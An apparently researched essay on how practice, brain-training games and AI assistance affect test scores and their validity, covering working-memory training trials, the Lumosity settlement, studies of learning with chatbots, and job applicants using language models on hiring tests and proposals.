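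Exposure to a test can raise scores without making them less informative, so it does not necessarily harm validity. *The cognitive reflection test is robust to multiple exposures* (Bialek and Pennycook, 2017) combined six datasets with about 2,500 people. Those who remembered the test scored 0.57 SD higher. The paper also compared how well scores predicted other measures, such as numeracy and susceptibility to common reasoning errors, among people with and without prior exposure. Only three comparisons differed significantly, and in all three the test predicted better among people who had seen it before.

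Meyer and colleagues likewise found that people's latest scores predicted their results on the SAT, an American college admissions test, about as well as their first scores did. They explain this by treating a later score as the first score, plus any improvement from further reflection, plus error. Later scores remain valid if the error is small and the improvement reflects the same disposition as the first score. Both conditions seemed to hold. People missed 90% of the questions they had missed on the previous attempt, and only those who kept spending time on the test improved. Their improvement carried over to a modified version with different answers, so they had not merely memorised the solutions.

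Meyer and colleagues go further and argue that someone who doubts an answer, looks up the solution and remembers it has shown the curiosity and patience that the test is meant to detect. This is persuasive for volunteers who gain nothing from a high score, but much less so for job applicants, who have a reason to look up the answers whether or not they doubted their own. The participants in these studies also received little or no feedback, and most in Bialek and Pennycook's data had seen the test no more than three times. The findings are good evidence that familiarity alone does little damage, but an employer can't infer from them what would happen if jobs depended on the score.

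### Who gets to practise

Coaching is unfair if only some applicants can afford it. Sommer and Arendasy report that older studies found people with wealthier and better educated parents had more access to preparation, but more recent studies have not. They suggest that cheap and free materials may have closed the gap.

Paying more for preparation does not seem to help much, at least in medical admissions. In a survey of 7,903 applicants who took Germany's medical aptitude test, *The impact of preparatory activities on the largest clinical aptitude test* found that those who prepared with books and courses scored higher, but that motivation mattered more than money. The University of Fribourg's *Test preparation breeds success* concludes that following the official advice for the Swiss equivalent works as well as commercial preparation.

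Uneven practice affects individual applicants far more than it affects a test's validity. Suppose that half of all applicants practise and gain 0.4 SD, and that practice is unrelated to ability or later performance. The test's validity would fall from 0.31 to 0.30, a change too small for an employer to notice. But if the employer hires the top 5%, about 70% of the jobs go to people who practised, although the two groups are equally able. Practice would have to add about 2 SD to half of applicants' scores to reduce validity from 0.31 to 0.22, the size of the drop between the older estimates and the newer ones. Ordinary practice is therefore unlikely to explain that drop, unless it also changes what the test measures, as Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad found.

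Several psychologists have therefore proposed letting everyone practise until their scores stop rising, so that the remaining differences owe less to preparation. The German Aerospace Center, which tests pilots for airlines, has tried this by giving all applicants free training software that closely resembled the real tests and advising them to complete each module 20 times. In *Computer-Based Training and Repeated Test Performance*, Hermes, Maier and colleagues analysed 212 licensed pilots who took the tests twice. The amount of training correlated at 0.27 with their scores the first time and at 0.01 the second time, which suggests that by then most had little left to gain from more practice. Their scores still rose by 0.37 SD between the two attempts, compared with gains of 0.85 to 1.02 SD in an earlier study of flight school applicants.

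The study had no group without training, so taking the real tests once could have been enough to even out the differences. Hermes and colleagues consider this unlikely, because in other studies training between two attempts still raised scores. They measured test results rather than flying, so their study cannot show whether free practice makes the scores better at predicting who will be a good pilot.

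Equal access also doesn't guarantee equal benefit. Sommer and Arendasy report that people with higher ability gain more from retesting, but Pallentin and colleagues found no significant differences in how fast people's overall scores improved. Practice can't remove differences that arose long before the test, either. Brookings' *Exam ready*, on American college admissions, supports wider access to preparation but says it is unlikely to narrow the score gaps between social classes by much.

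Free practice makes comparisons between applicants fairer by inflating everyone's score, but an employer who keeps an old pass mark will then pass too many applicants. If 20% of applicants passed before and practice adds 0.4 standard deviations to every score, about a third will now pass.

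## Scores used to show that training or a tool improves thinking

A company that sells brain-training games can usually show that its customers' scores go up, which is unsurprising because job applicants also improve with practice. Higher game scores are weak evidence for the company's more valuable claim that its customers also think better at work or at school.

People who are good at holding information in mind tend to reason well and do well at memory games. Arguments that memory training improves reasoning often start from this correlation, but the training may add little except skill at the game. Expecting a higher game score to improve reasoning is causal Goodhart, the same mistake as drilling pupils in word lists to improve their reasoning.

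Suppose scores on a memory game correlate at 0.5 with reasoning, and a month of training raises the average score by 2 SD. Someone relying on the correlation would predict that reasoning improves by 1 SD, or 15 IQ points. If only a tenth of the rise comes from better memory and the rest from skill at the game, the predicted improvement is 0.1 SD, or 1.5 points. Even this smaller improvement requires better memory to cause better reasoning, when both could depend on something else.

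### Working-memory training

Working memory is the ability to hold a small amount of information in mind while using it. One way to train it is the n-back task, in which a person follows a series of items and responds whenever one matches the item *n* steps earlier. If *n* is 2 and the letters are K, T, K, the second K is a match. In the dual version, the person keeps track of spoken letters and positions on a screen at the same time. An adaptive program makes the task harder as the person improves.

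Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues claimed in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008) that practising dual n-back raises fluid intelligence, the ability to reason and solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge. Their volunteers trained for about 25 minutes a day on 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. Afterwards they did better on matrix puzzles than untrained volunteers, and those who had trained for longer gained more. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, the difference between trained and untrained people explained 7% of the variance in intelligence scores and 17% of the variance in digit span, a memory test in which people repeat lists of numbers. The finding attracted attention because matrix puzzles look nothing like the n-back task, so the training seemed to produce far transfer (improvement on tasks unlike the practised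 one) as well as near transfer to similar tasks.

The untrained volunteers were a passive control group, which took the tests twice without training in between. This controls for the retest effect, which both groups share. But people who have trained for weeks may also expect to improve, or try harder because they want the effort to have been worthwhile. An active control group, which spends the same time on a different but equally demanding task, should share these effects.

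The choice of control group can greatly change the result. Suppose retesting raises matrix scores by 0.4 SD, expectation and effort add 0.2 SD, and better reasoning adds 0.1 SD, so the trained group gains 0.7 SD. A passive control group gains only the 0.4 SD from retesting, so the training seems to add 0.3 SD, three times its real effect. An active control group also gains the 0.2 SD from expectation and effort, which leaves a difference of 0.1 SD.

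*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, a 2013 trial, used both an active and an untrained control group. One group of young adults completed 20 sessions of adaptive dual n-back, a matched group spent 20 sessions tracking moving objects, and a third group did not train. Both trained groups became much better at their own task and were still better six months later. Neither improved more than the untrained group on any other measure, including fluid intelligence, reading, processing speed and other tests of working memory.

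Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2016), in *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, found the same among 57 people aged 30 to 60. After five weeks, those who practised dual n-back had improved no more in working memory, speed or fluid intelligence than those who trained their processing speed. A trial this small could easily miss a gain of 0.2 SD, so it is stronger evidence against large effects than against small ones.

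Some of the evidence is positive. *Working Memory Training in Schizophrenia and Healthy Populations*, a 2014 review, lists several studies in which dual n-back improved other memory tasks, and it also describes support for far transfer. Some of the memory studies used active controls, so passive control groups cannot explain every positive result. Some gains might instead appear because researchers relied on a single test of each ability, a practice that others have questioned, according to *DNB FAQ*, a long independent guide to the research. A gain on one matrix test could come from a trick that helps with matrices, but gains across several different reasoning tests would be much harder to explain that way.

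If working memory causes fluid intelligence, enlarging it should make people more intelligent, and training studies are meant to test this. But when training raises n-back scores and not scores on other memory tests, it has probably not enlarged working memory, so the trial leaves open whether a larger working memory would help. Either way, people who buy the training will most likely get a lasting improvement at n-back and little or no improvement in reasoning.

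### The Lumosity case

Lumosity, a subscription service with 40 games, became the best-known example of selling such gains as better thinking. Subscriptions cost from $14.95 for a month to $299.95 for life. In January 2016 its developer, Lumos Labs, settled charges brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC alleged that Lumos Labs had advertised that playing for 10 to 15 minutes, three or four times a week, would help people do better at school, at work and in sport. Other advertisements suggested that the games could delay dementia or help people recover from a stroke. The company also claimed that scientific studies proved these benefits.

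Lumos Labs customers could track their game scores and compare them with other people's. In its advice to other businesses, the FTC asked whether a rising score shows better memory and focus in daily life, or only that the person "got better at playing the game". The company had also promised students higher scores on standard tests of cognitive ability. Higher test scores would be somewhat better evidence than higher game scores, but practice can raise them too.

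The company paid $2 million, and the order suspended the rest of a $50 million judgment because of the company's finances. It needs competent scientific evidence before it makes such claims again. For many of those claims, that means testing on people. *Lumosity to pay $2M to settle deceptive ad allegations* (Perrone, 2016) noted that more than 70 researchers had criticised the brain-training industry's claims in 2014.

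The FTC argued that the company lacked evidence for its promises, so the settlement doesn't prove that the games have no effect. Requiring that evidence is sensible in an industry whose customers see their own scores rise every week, which looks like proof that the games work. Only a comparison with people who did something else could show whether the rise reflects better thinking.

### Performance with AI and without it

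AI assistance can raise a score at once, without any practice. A student may hand in a much better essay with a chatbot's help, but finding out whether she has become a better writer requires testing her later without it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, defines the change in skill as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ and K₁ are a person's unaided ability before and after a period of using AI. The work produced during that period can improve even when ΔK is zero or negative.

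*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured both practice scores and later exam scores among about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with a plain version of GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints written with teachers' guidance, and some without AI. The plain version raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower than the control group on an exam without AI. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well as the control group on the exam. A well-designed tutor therefore seems to avoid the harm, which is what people usually cite the study to show. The study also suggests that practice scores can be a poor measure of learning, because they more than doubled among students who apparently learned no more than usual.

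The plain chatbot sometimes gave wrong answers, which students copied, so a more accurate model might do less harm. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, avoided wrong answers by giving GPT-5 the correct solution to every problem. In their first experiment, people recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems with or without the assistant, and then three more without it. The group that had the assistant for the first 12 solved 57% of the last three, while the control group solved 74%.

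That difference is probably an overestimate. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could pass this check by copying from the assistant. The second experiment used an unaided pretest instead. Among the 585 people who remained, the results were 71% and 77%, a difference of 0.20 SD. A third experiment also found a loss in reading comprehension.

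Most people in the second experiment's AI group said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. This difference doesn't show that hints are harmless, because participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, well above the control group, although neither group had any help. The non-users must have differed from the rest in some way that did not show up on three easy pretest problems, and the people who chose hints may have differed too.

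Participants also lost the assistant without warning just before the final problems, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so irritation or lower effort may explain some of the drop in performance. The experiments show that a session with AI can worsen the next few minutes of unaided work, but they can't show how long the effect lasts.

A large observational study of schoolwork found that aided and unaided scores can move in opposite directions for years. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to paste. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems, and unsupervised scores rose, as Fan reports. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a text problem fell by about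 25% relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would reduce the share of students answering a problem correctly from 70% to about 64%. A school that looked only at the unsupervised scores would have concluded that its students were improving.

### What the wider evidence supports

Other trials found that AI helped people learn. In the November 2026 edition of the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed a collection of 1,686 papers and found 52 with strong causal evidence, up from 20 in March. They concluded that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use helps consistently. Schwartz (2026) noted in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an *Education Week* article about the review, that nearly all the promising uses came with caveats.

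In one of the more encouraging trials, Contractor and Reyes asked 211 American undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 SD higher on a supervised test without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. In Sierra Leone, mathematics lessons that included an AI tutor raised scores by 0.26 SD after eight weeks. However, when Oreopoulos and colleagues added an AI tutor to a practice platform for almost 7,000 American pupils, it slowed their practice and did not improve their results on a later test overall.

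Researchers do not yet agree on which kind of assistance is best, so it is too early to treat "hints instead of answers" as a rule. The results of the Turkish trial favoured hints, but in a trial by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students, participants learned more when the AI immediately gave the answer with an explanation than when it first offered encouragement and hints. An explained answer may teach more than a bare one.

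Meta-analyses report much more positive results. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit by Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor who examined 14 of the meta-analyses and found serious flaws. Some of the underlying studies had a cruder version of the weakness in early brain-training research. One compared nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI with students who had no study sessions at all. The first group did better, as it surely would have if the instructor had taught the same sessions without AI.

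*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by František Bartoš and colleagues, combined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and found severe publication bias, meaning that favourable results were more likely to be published. It also found very large differences between studies. Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* describes a review by Alyssa Lawson and colleagues, who found that most comparisons of ChatGPT with ordinary teaching had not kept the teaching comparable. The 52 stronger papers are therefore a better guide than the much larger number of positive results, even though those 52 disagree with one another.

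### What users believe about their own skill

High satisfaction scores are poor evidence that an AI tutor works, because people are not good at noticing whether AI has taught them anything. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the Turkish students' sense of how much they had learned did not match their results. In a trial in England with 344 pupils aged 14 and 15, Kreijkes and colleagues found that those who took notes understood and remembered texts better than those who only used a chatbot, but the pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

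Workers seem more aware of the gap, at least in self-reports. *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (Mealha, 2026) reports on a survey of 9,684 working adults in Europe and the Americas. Just over half said AI had made them appear more experienced than they are, and 64% had used it for work they could not have done alone. A quarter worried that their employer overestimated them, and 19% said that AI-assisted work had contributed to a promotion.

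Use.AI, which ran the survey, sells access to AI models and could benefit from a finding that AI makes people look good. It also didn't test the workers' skills, so the figures describe beliefs. They still suggest a problem for managers, who have long judged what people can do by their finished work. If many people can now produce work beyond their own ability, a report or program is weaker evidence of its author's ability than it used to be.

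### When aided performance is the right measure

One reply is that unaided tests measure something that matters less and less. Employers do not ask accountants to add columns by hand, and using AI well is a professional skill. If the tool is always available, employers should judge the aided work, since that is what they will get.

Testing people with the tool is appropriate when the claim is about output. If a firm wants to know whether an assistant improves its reports, it should compare reports written with and without it, on the tasks its staff really do. A test of the staff without the assistant would not measure this. The comparison could provide evidence that people write better reports with the tool, but not that the tool has made them better thinkers.

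Even for output, the reply depends on whether someone can catch the tool's mistakes. Fan cites field experiments in which AI improved work on tasks within its abilities and made it worse on tasks beyond them. Ihor Herasymov, the head of Use.AI, told Mealha that he becomes concerned when people cannot recognise a wrong answer or explain why a right one is appropriate. If the tool rarely fails on routine tasks, an average score on them will not show this weakness, so the test has to include some problems that the tool gets wrong.

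The reply is weakest for people who are still learning. Fan distinguishes using an existing skill from forming a new one. An experienced programmer who hands over routine code may lose little, but a beginner may lose the practice she needs to become experienced. Experienced people can also be beginners at a particular task. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and were not significantly faster.

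Someone who learns without AI can still use it afterwards, so its later availability is not by itself a reason to learn with it. A better reason is that learning with AI takes less time. Barcaui asked 85 Brazilian undergraduates to prepare a presentation with ChatGPT or with ordinary study materials. The ChatGPT group spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the other group, and scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. A student with no further use for the subject might reasonably accept that trade-off, but one who needs it for next year's course probably should not.

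Work done with AI can also hide differences between people that matter later. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete without supervision. Two users can produce equally good code with AI even if one has used it to learn and the other to avoid practising. Yao's data suggest that supervised contests which ban AI admit users who learned and screen out those who avoided practice. The study is observational, so other differences between the users could explain the pattern, but it gives managers a reason to consider more than AI-aided output when they decide whom to trust with harder work.

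### Testing a claim of better thinking

A fair test of whether training or a tool improves thinking starts by assigning people to groups at random. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Because people chose whether to ask, the difference may have arisen because weaker puzzle-solvers asked more often. The control group should also spend as much time as the other group on something that seems equally useful. In a test of an AI tutor, the control group could have the same lesson with the same teacher and a good textbook instead of the tutor.

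The outcome should be measured with a test that neither group has practised, taken under supervision and without the tool. As with matrix puzzles, several different tests are better than one, and they should measure the ability the seller promises to improve. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who programmed with AI and 26 who did not. One measure was whether they could recall a line of their own code. This is a reasonable sign of attention, but someone can be a good programmer without remembering a line word for word.

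The same study shows why a delay matters. Right after the session, 85% of the students who had worked without AI recalled a line accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used it. Two days later the figures were 65% and 45%, so the gap had almost halved. But the share who could recall nothing stayed at 4% among students who had worked without AI and rose from 24% to 41% among those who had used it. A seller could choose whichever measure and date looked best, so researchers should fix both in advance. Two days is also very short for a claim about lasting ability, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether gains from AI last long term.

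The trial must also be large enough to detect a plausible effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 SD at the usual significance threshold, a simple comparison needs about 390 people in each group. Adjusting for scores on an unaided pretest that correlates at 0.7 with the final test cuts this to about 200. Few of the trials of brain training or AI assistance described here were that large, which helps explain why their results conflict.

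## Job applicants who take tests with the help of AI

A good score on an ability test is informative because it is hard to get without the ability. Economists would call such a score a signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, a signal reveals who is able if able people can produce it so much more easily than others that only they find it worth the effort. Language models can make a good score easy for everyone to get.

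Personality questionnaires have always been fairly easy to fake, because they ask people to describe themselves. Ability tests were harder to fake, even when they were unproctored (taken without supervision, usually at home and online). As Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf (2024) explain in *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests*, a cheat had to find someone willing to help, and a helper of the same ability was little use. Few applicants seem to have done this. Earlier studies that they cite found low rates of cheating, and scores only slightly higher without supervision. An applicant with a chatbot no longer needs a human helper.

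How much damage this does depends on whom AI helps most. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model a signal as

*s* = *e* + *b* + ε,

where *e* is a person's expertise, *b* is the boost that person gets from AI, and ε is noise. (Their equation also includes effort, but in equilibrium everyone makes the same effort, so it does not affect the comparison.) An employer who judges expertise from the signal makes an average squared error of (1 − ρ²) × Var(*e*), where ρ is the correlation between signal and expertise.

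Suppose expertise and noise each have a variance of 1. Without AI, ρ² is 1/2 and the error is 0.5. If AI adds boosts with a variance of 2 that are unrelated to expertise, ρ² falls to 1/4 and the error rises to 0.75. But if experts get more out of AI, so that boost and expertise have a covariance of 1, ρ² is 2/3 and the error is 0.33, which makes the signal more informative than it was without AI.

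AI help is unlikely to raise every applicant's score equally on an ability test that a model can complete by itself. Applicants who submit the model's answers gain the difference between the model's score and their own, so the weakest reasoners gain the most. If everyone submitted the model's answers, the employer would learn nothing about the applicants.

### What language models score on hiring tests

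In late 2023, Hickman and colleagues gave two commercial tests for graduate jobs to GPT-3.5, which was free, and GPT-4, which required a subscription. The verbal test asks whether a statement about a passage is true, false or impossible to judge. The quantitative test asks for the missing number in a series. The researchers compared the models' scores with those of real applicants, 38,896 for the verbal test and 9,253 for the number series.

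GPT-4 scored at about the 95th percentile on the verbal test but only at the 12th on number series. GPT-3.5 scored at the 45th percentile on the verbal test and the 5th on number series. The researchers also tried six ways of wording the request. When they gave the models only the question, GPT-3.5's verbal score fell to the 9th percentile, while GPT-4 still reached the 91st. Applicants with the better model therefore did not need to know much about prompting to do well on the verbal test.

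Employers could take some comfort from the number-series results until OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem before answering. Hickman tried o1 on commercial tests for entry-level professional jobs and found that it did much better than GPT-4. In Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over*, he concluded that few, if any, unproctored tests would remain safe from this kind of cheating.

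Visual tests remained difficult for AI for longer. *How Well Do Multimodal Large Language Models Score on Visual Personnel Assessments*, a master's thesis by Liu (2025), reports that three models that can process images reached only about the 50th percentile on a set of visual ability tests used in hiring. An applicant who copied their answers unchanged could avoid a low score but could not get into the top tenth. On a visual personality test, the same models scored above the 98th percentile for conscientiousness, a trait most employers want.

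In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap. They wrote harder versions of the tasks in a standard intelligence test and gave them to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. One task presented the same kind of algebra puzzle either in words or as a picture of balanced scales. Performance quickly approached mastery on the verbal version but improved more slowly on the pictures. Across all the tasks, 3.1 Pro had more than 50 times the odds of a correct answer that 1.5 Flash had. A gain that large would raise a model's accuracy on a question from 50% to 98%.

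Models have also improved on tasks that more closely resemble professional work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses 615 questions. The average score rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 87.2% for GPT-5.4 and 88.0% for Claude Fable 5. On a stricter score for complete answers, the same models achieved 13.2%, 47.6% and 50.9%. These are not hiring tests, and an applicant does not need a perfect answer to beat other applicants.

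However, *You Are Rejected!* (Fu and Shi, 2025) gave leading models a widely used questionnaire for hiring software and algorithm engineers, and the models' answers often differed from the company's own solutions. Strong reasoning may be of limited help when the right answer depends on what a particular employer wants. Number series and verbal reasoning questions lack this protection against AI help because their answers can be worked out without knowing the employer's preferences.

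### How many applicants use AI

Even when a model can pass a test, applicants may not be using it. In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool examined large archives of applicants' scores on two cognitive tests and one personality test. If many applicants had started to cheat successfully, average scores should have risen after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The changes were close to zero, with some tests rising and others falling. The researchers also examined age, since younger people use chatbots more, and found no meaningful support for widespread cheating.

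This is the most direct evidence on score inflation, because it does not depend on anyone's honesty or suspicions. It has two weaknesses. Any period that starts in November 2022 includes many months when the available models were poor at number series. The mix of applicants may also have changed. If AI made applying easier and more weak candidates applied, their low scores could have hidden some inflation.

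In *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026) asked applicants who had just completed a real assessment, with cognitive and other components, whether they had used generative AI. Among 5,675 applicants in the third quarter of 2024, fewer than 3% reported using it, though up to 19% reported using it in combination with resources such as search engines. Reported use was higher among 3,356 applicants a year later.

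Robie and colleagues also tested three warnings against using AI. In 2024, some applicants saw a message about the consequences, some saw an educational message, and others saw reasons not to use it. All three groups reported less AI use than applicants who saw no warning, with limited evidence that the message about consequences worked best. That message reduced reported use again in 2025.

However, a warning can lower reported use both by persuading some applicants not to use AI and by persuading others not to admit it. Someone who has just read about the consequences of cheating has more reason to keep quiet. The experiment is good evidence that warnings change what applicants report, and a warning is easy to add, so it is probably worth trying. But the true reduction in AI use could be smaller than the reported one.

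For the same reason, the 3% is best treated as a minimum for AI use on its own. Applicants who used AI did not score systematically higher or lower on job fit, which suggests that the average benefit was small. It could also mean that AI raised weaker applicants to the level of the rest. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing their scores with and without AI.

Employers' reports sound much more alarming. The Institute of Student Employers (ISE, 2026), a British association of organisations that recruit students and graduates, found that 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct by candidates, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024. But 47% described the misconduct as occasional, and the survey counted employers rather than candidates, and most employers assess many candidates.

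A very low rate of misconduct can produce a figure like 92%. If an employer notices something suspicious about one candidate in a thousand and assesses 2,500 candidates, the chance that it notices at least one case is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. In the ISE survey, the average graduate job attracted 141 applications, so an employer with 18 vacancies would have about 2,500 applicants. The figure would also rise if each employer received more applications, even if candidates behaved no worse.

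Many of the incidents also did not involve ability tests. According to Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026), 66% of the employers reported at least one case of AI misuse in an interview, compared with 47% for online assessments. The survey includes suspicions as well as confirmed cases, and both recruiters and AI detectors make mistakes. In a survey described in HRreview's *Fears of AI cheating in hiring 'overblown'*, 62% of recruitment and personnel staff believed that candidates were using AI to cheat, but only 26% had seen evidence of it. Clevry, the company behind that survey, sells assessments and has an interest in reassuring its customers, but its figures still illustrate how much more common suspicion can be than evidence. However, employers who do not look for cheating will not find it, and ISE reported in 2025 that 30% had no approach to detecting or addressing misconduct.

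Surveys of candidates produce figures between these extremes. In the Early Careers Survey 2025, one in ten students said they had used AI to complete online tests or during interviews, according to Prospects Luminate. Hickman mentioned an industry survey that put AI use on unproctored high-stakes tests at nearly a third of applicants. Hogrefe's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Faking in Personality Assessment* cites surveys in which 29% to 38% said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI for recruitment assessments, which measures willingness rather than behaviour.

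These figures measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The self-reports and archived scores suggest that, at least until recently, most applicants did not gain much from using AI. The employer surveys suggest that almost every large recruiter has met, or thinks it has met, an applicant who tried to. None of the figures measures how many of the people hired had used AI, which is what an employer most needs to know.

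### A small rise in the average, a large effect at the top

A few applicants can distort a shortlist without changing the average score much. Suppose 3% of applicants use AI to raise their scores by 1 SD and are otherwise as able as the rest. The average score rises by only 0.03 SD. An employer who interviews the top tenth must set the cut-off 1.33 SD above the old average. About 9% of the honest applicants pass it, compared with 37% of those who used AI. The AI users who pass are 1.1% of all applicants (0.03 × 0.37), so they fill about 11% of the shortlist. If 15% of applicants use AI in this way, the average rises by 0.15 SD and they fill about 45% of the shortlist.

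Assuming that AI raises each user's score by a fixed 1 SD may understate how much it distorts the results. Under that assumption, the strongest applicants keep their advantage even if they use AI, so the scores still contain information. But an applicant who copies a model's answers gets the model's score, whatever their own ability. The table below includes this case, using GPT-4's verbal score, which is at the 95th percentile. The last column assumes that honest scores have a validity of 0.31 and that AI users would perform as well on the job, on average, as other applicants.

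| Applicants who use AI | Effect on their scores | Rise in average score (SD) | AI users' share of the top tenth | Expected job performance of the top tenth (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 0% | 0.54 |
| 3% | Add 1 SD | 0.03 | 11% | 0.53 |
| 15% | Add 1 SD | 0.15 | 45% | 0.49 |
| 3% | Replaced by the 95th percentile | 0.05 | 30% | 0.41 |
| 15% | Replaced by the 95th percentile | 0.25 | 58% | 0.27 |

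If only 3% of applicants copy the model's answers, the employer loses about a quarter of the benefit of testing. The correlation between score and performance among all applicants falls only from 0.31 to 0.29, so a conventional validity study would probably miss the problem. If 15% copy them, the employer loses half the benefit and the correlation falls to 0.24.

Dabdoub and Pool's result can therefore be correct even if some applicants are copying strong answers. A change close to zero is hard to reconcile with 15% of applicants doing so, since that should raise the average by a quarter of an SD, but it is easy to reconcile with 3%. Copying at that lower rate would be easier to detect at the top of the distribution. If 3% of applicants moved to the 95th percentile, the share above the old cut-off for the top tenth would rise from 10% to 12.7%, which would be obvious in a large archive.

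When AI raises some applicants' test scores by 1 SD, it harms their rivals more than the employer, as uneven practice does. If 15% of applicants gain that much, the shortlist is only slightly worse than before, but nearly half the places go to people who used AI. Using AI also takes almost no time, unlike practice.

The calculation also assumes that AI users are a random sample of applicants. As with leaked answers, the shortlist will be worse than the table suggests if weaker applicants are more likely to cheat, and better if most users would have done well anyway.

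### When help does not spoil the test

Applicants can use AI without copying its answers. Lievens and Dunlop (2025), in *Effects of applicants' use of Generative AI in personnel selection*, treat AI use as a form of coaching. They draw on test-coaching research to discuss three scenarios for average scores and validity, and argue that some uses could benefit both applicants and employers. The three causes of retest score gains described earlier suggest how this could work.

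AI help is harmful when it supplies answers the applicant could not have produced. Average scores rise, but the test becomes less valid because scores depend partly on who used AI.

AI could also remove obstacles unrelated to reasoning. An applicant who has never seen a number-series test could ask a chatbot to explain the format the day before, or someone with dyslexia could ask it to rephrase confusing instructions. This is the most benign case, because average scores and validity would both rise as fewer able people did badly for irrelevant reasons. The rise in average scores would probably be as small as it is with other kinds of familiarisation.

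Finally, an applicant might use AI as a tutor for several weeks and learn to reason better with proportions or arguments. Her score and ability would rise together, so the test would remain about as valid as before. Employers should not expect much of this, because test preparation rarely improves anything beyond the practised skill.

Which case applies depends more on when and how applicants use AI than on how many of them do. AI help is mostly harmless before the test and mostly harmful when a chatbot answers questions during it. This is one reason a single figure for "AI use" is hard to interpret. A survey may count applicants who asked for practice questions together with those who copied the answers, even though the two uses have opposite effects on validity.

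Alan Redman, Clevry's chief science officer, told HRreview that the tools candidates use to game the process often involve skills employers want. That may justify letting everyone use AI in a test, but it doesn't justify secret use in a test meant to be taken alone, because honest applicants get no chance to show the same skills.

In *A Consideration of Immediate and Long‐Term Consequences of Generative AI Usage in Selection*, a reply to Lievens and Dunlop, Mirowska argues that employers can benefit from applicants' use of AI only if they deliberately build it into the selection process, so that they assess the right things. Otherwise, she argues, AI use may undermine predictions of job performance and later harm working relationships. There is little direct evidence so far for the predicted harm to working relationships.

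### AI-written applications

Cover letters are a much cruder sign of ability than tests, but researchers can sometimes observe who used AI to write them. This makes them useful for studying what happens when a signal becomes easy to produce. Most of the evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs such as building a web page. Each bid includes a price and a written proposal. In April 2023, the site gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a tool that wrote a proposal with one click.

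Before language models became common, tailoring a proposal to the job took effort and predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that at that time, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

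Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the launch of the tool more closely in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, using more than 5 million proposals. Using the tool made a proposal 1.31 SD more tailored, as measured by shared keywords, and people whose earlier proposals were less tailored gained the most. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's reply fell by 52%. It also fell for proposals written without the tool, because employers could not tell them apart, so people who still wrote their own proposals lost part of the reward for doing so.

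The decline appeared within a month and was larger among employers who had hired for similar jobs before. Employers paid more attention to workers' records on the site instead, and the correlation between reputation scores and replies rose by 22%. This may be sensible for each employer, but it makes it harder for a capable newcomer to get a first job.

To estimate the effect of losing the signal completely, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market and simulated it without informative proposals. Employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. One reason is that more able workers tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage when employers could compare little except prices. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers lost hardly anything, because the lower wages offset the drop in workers' ability.

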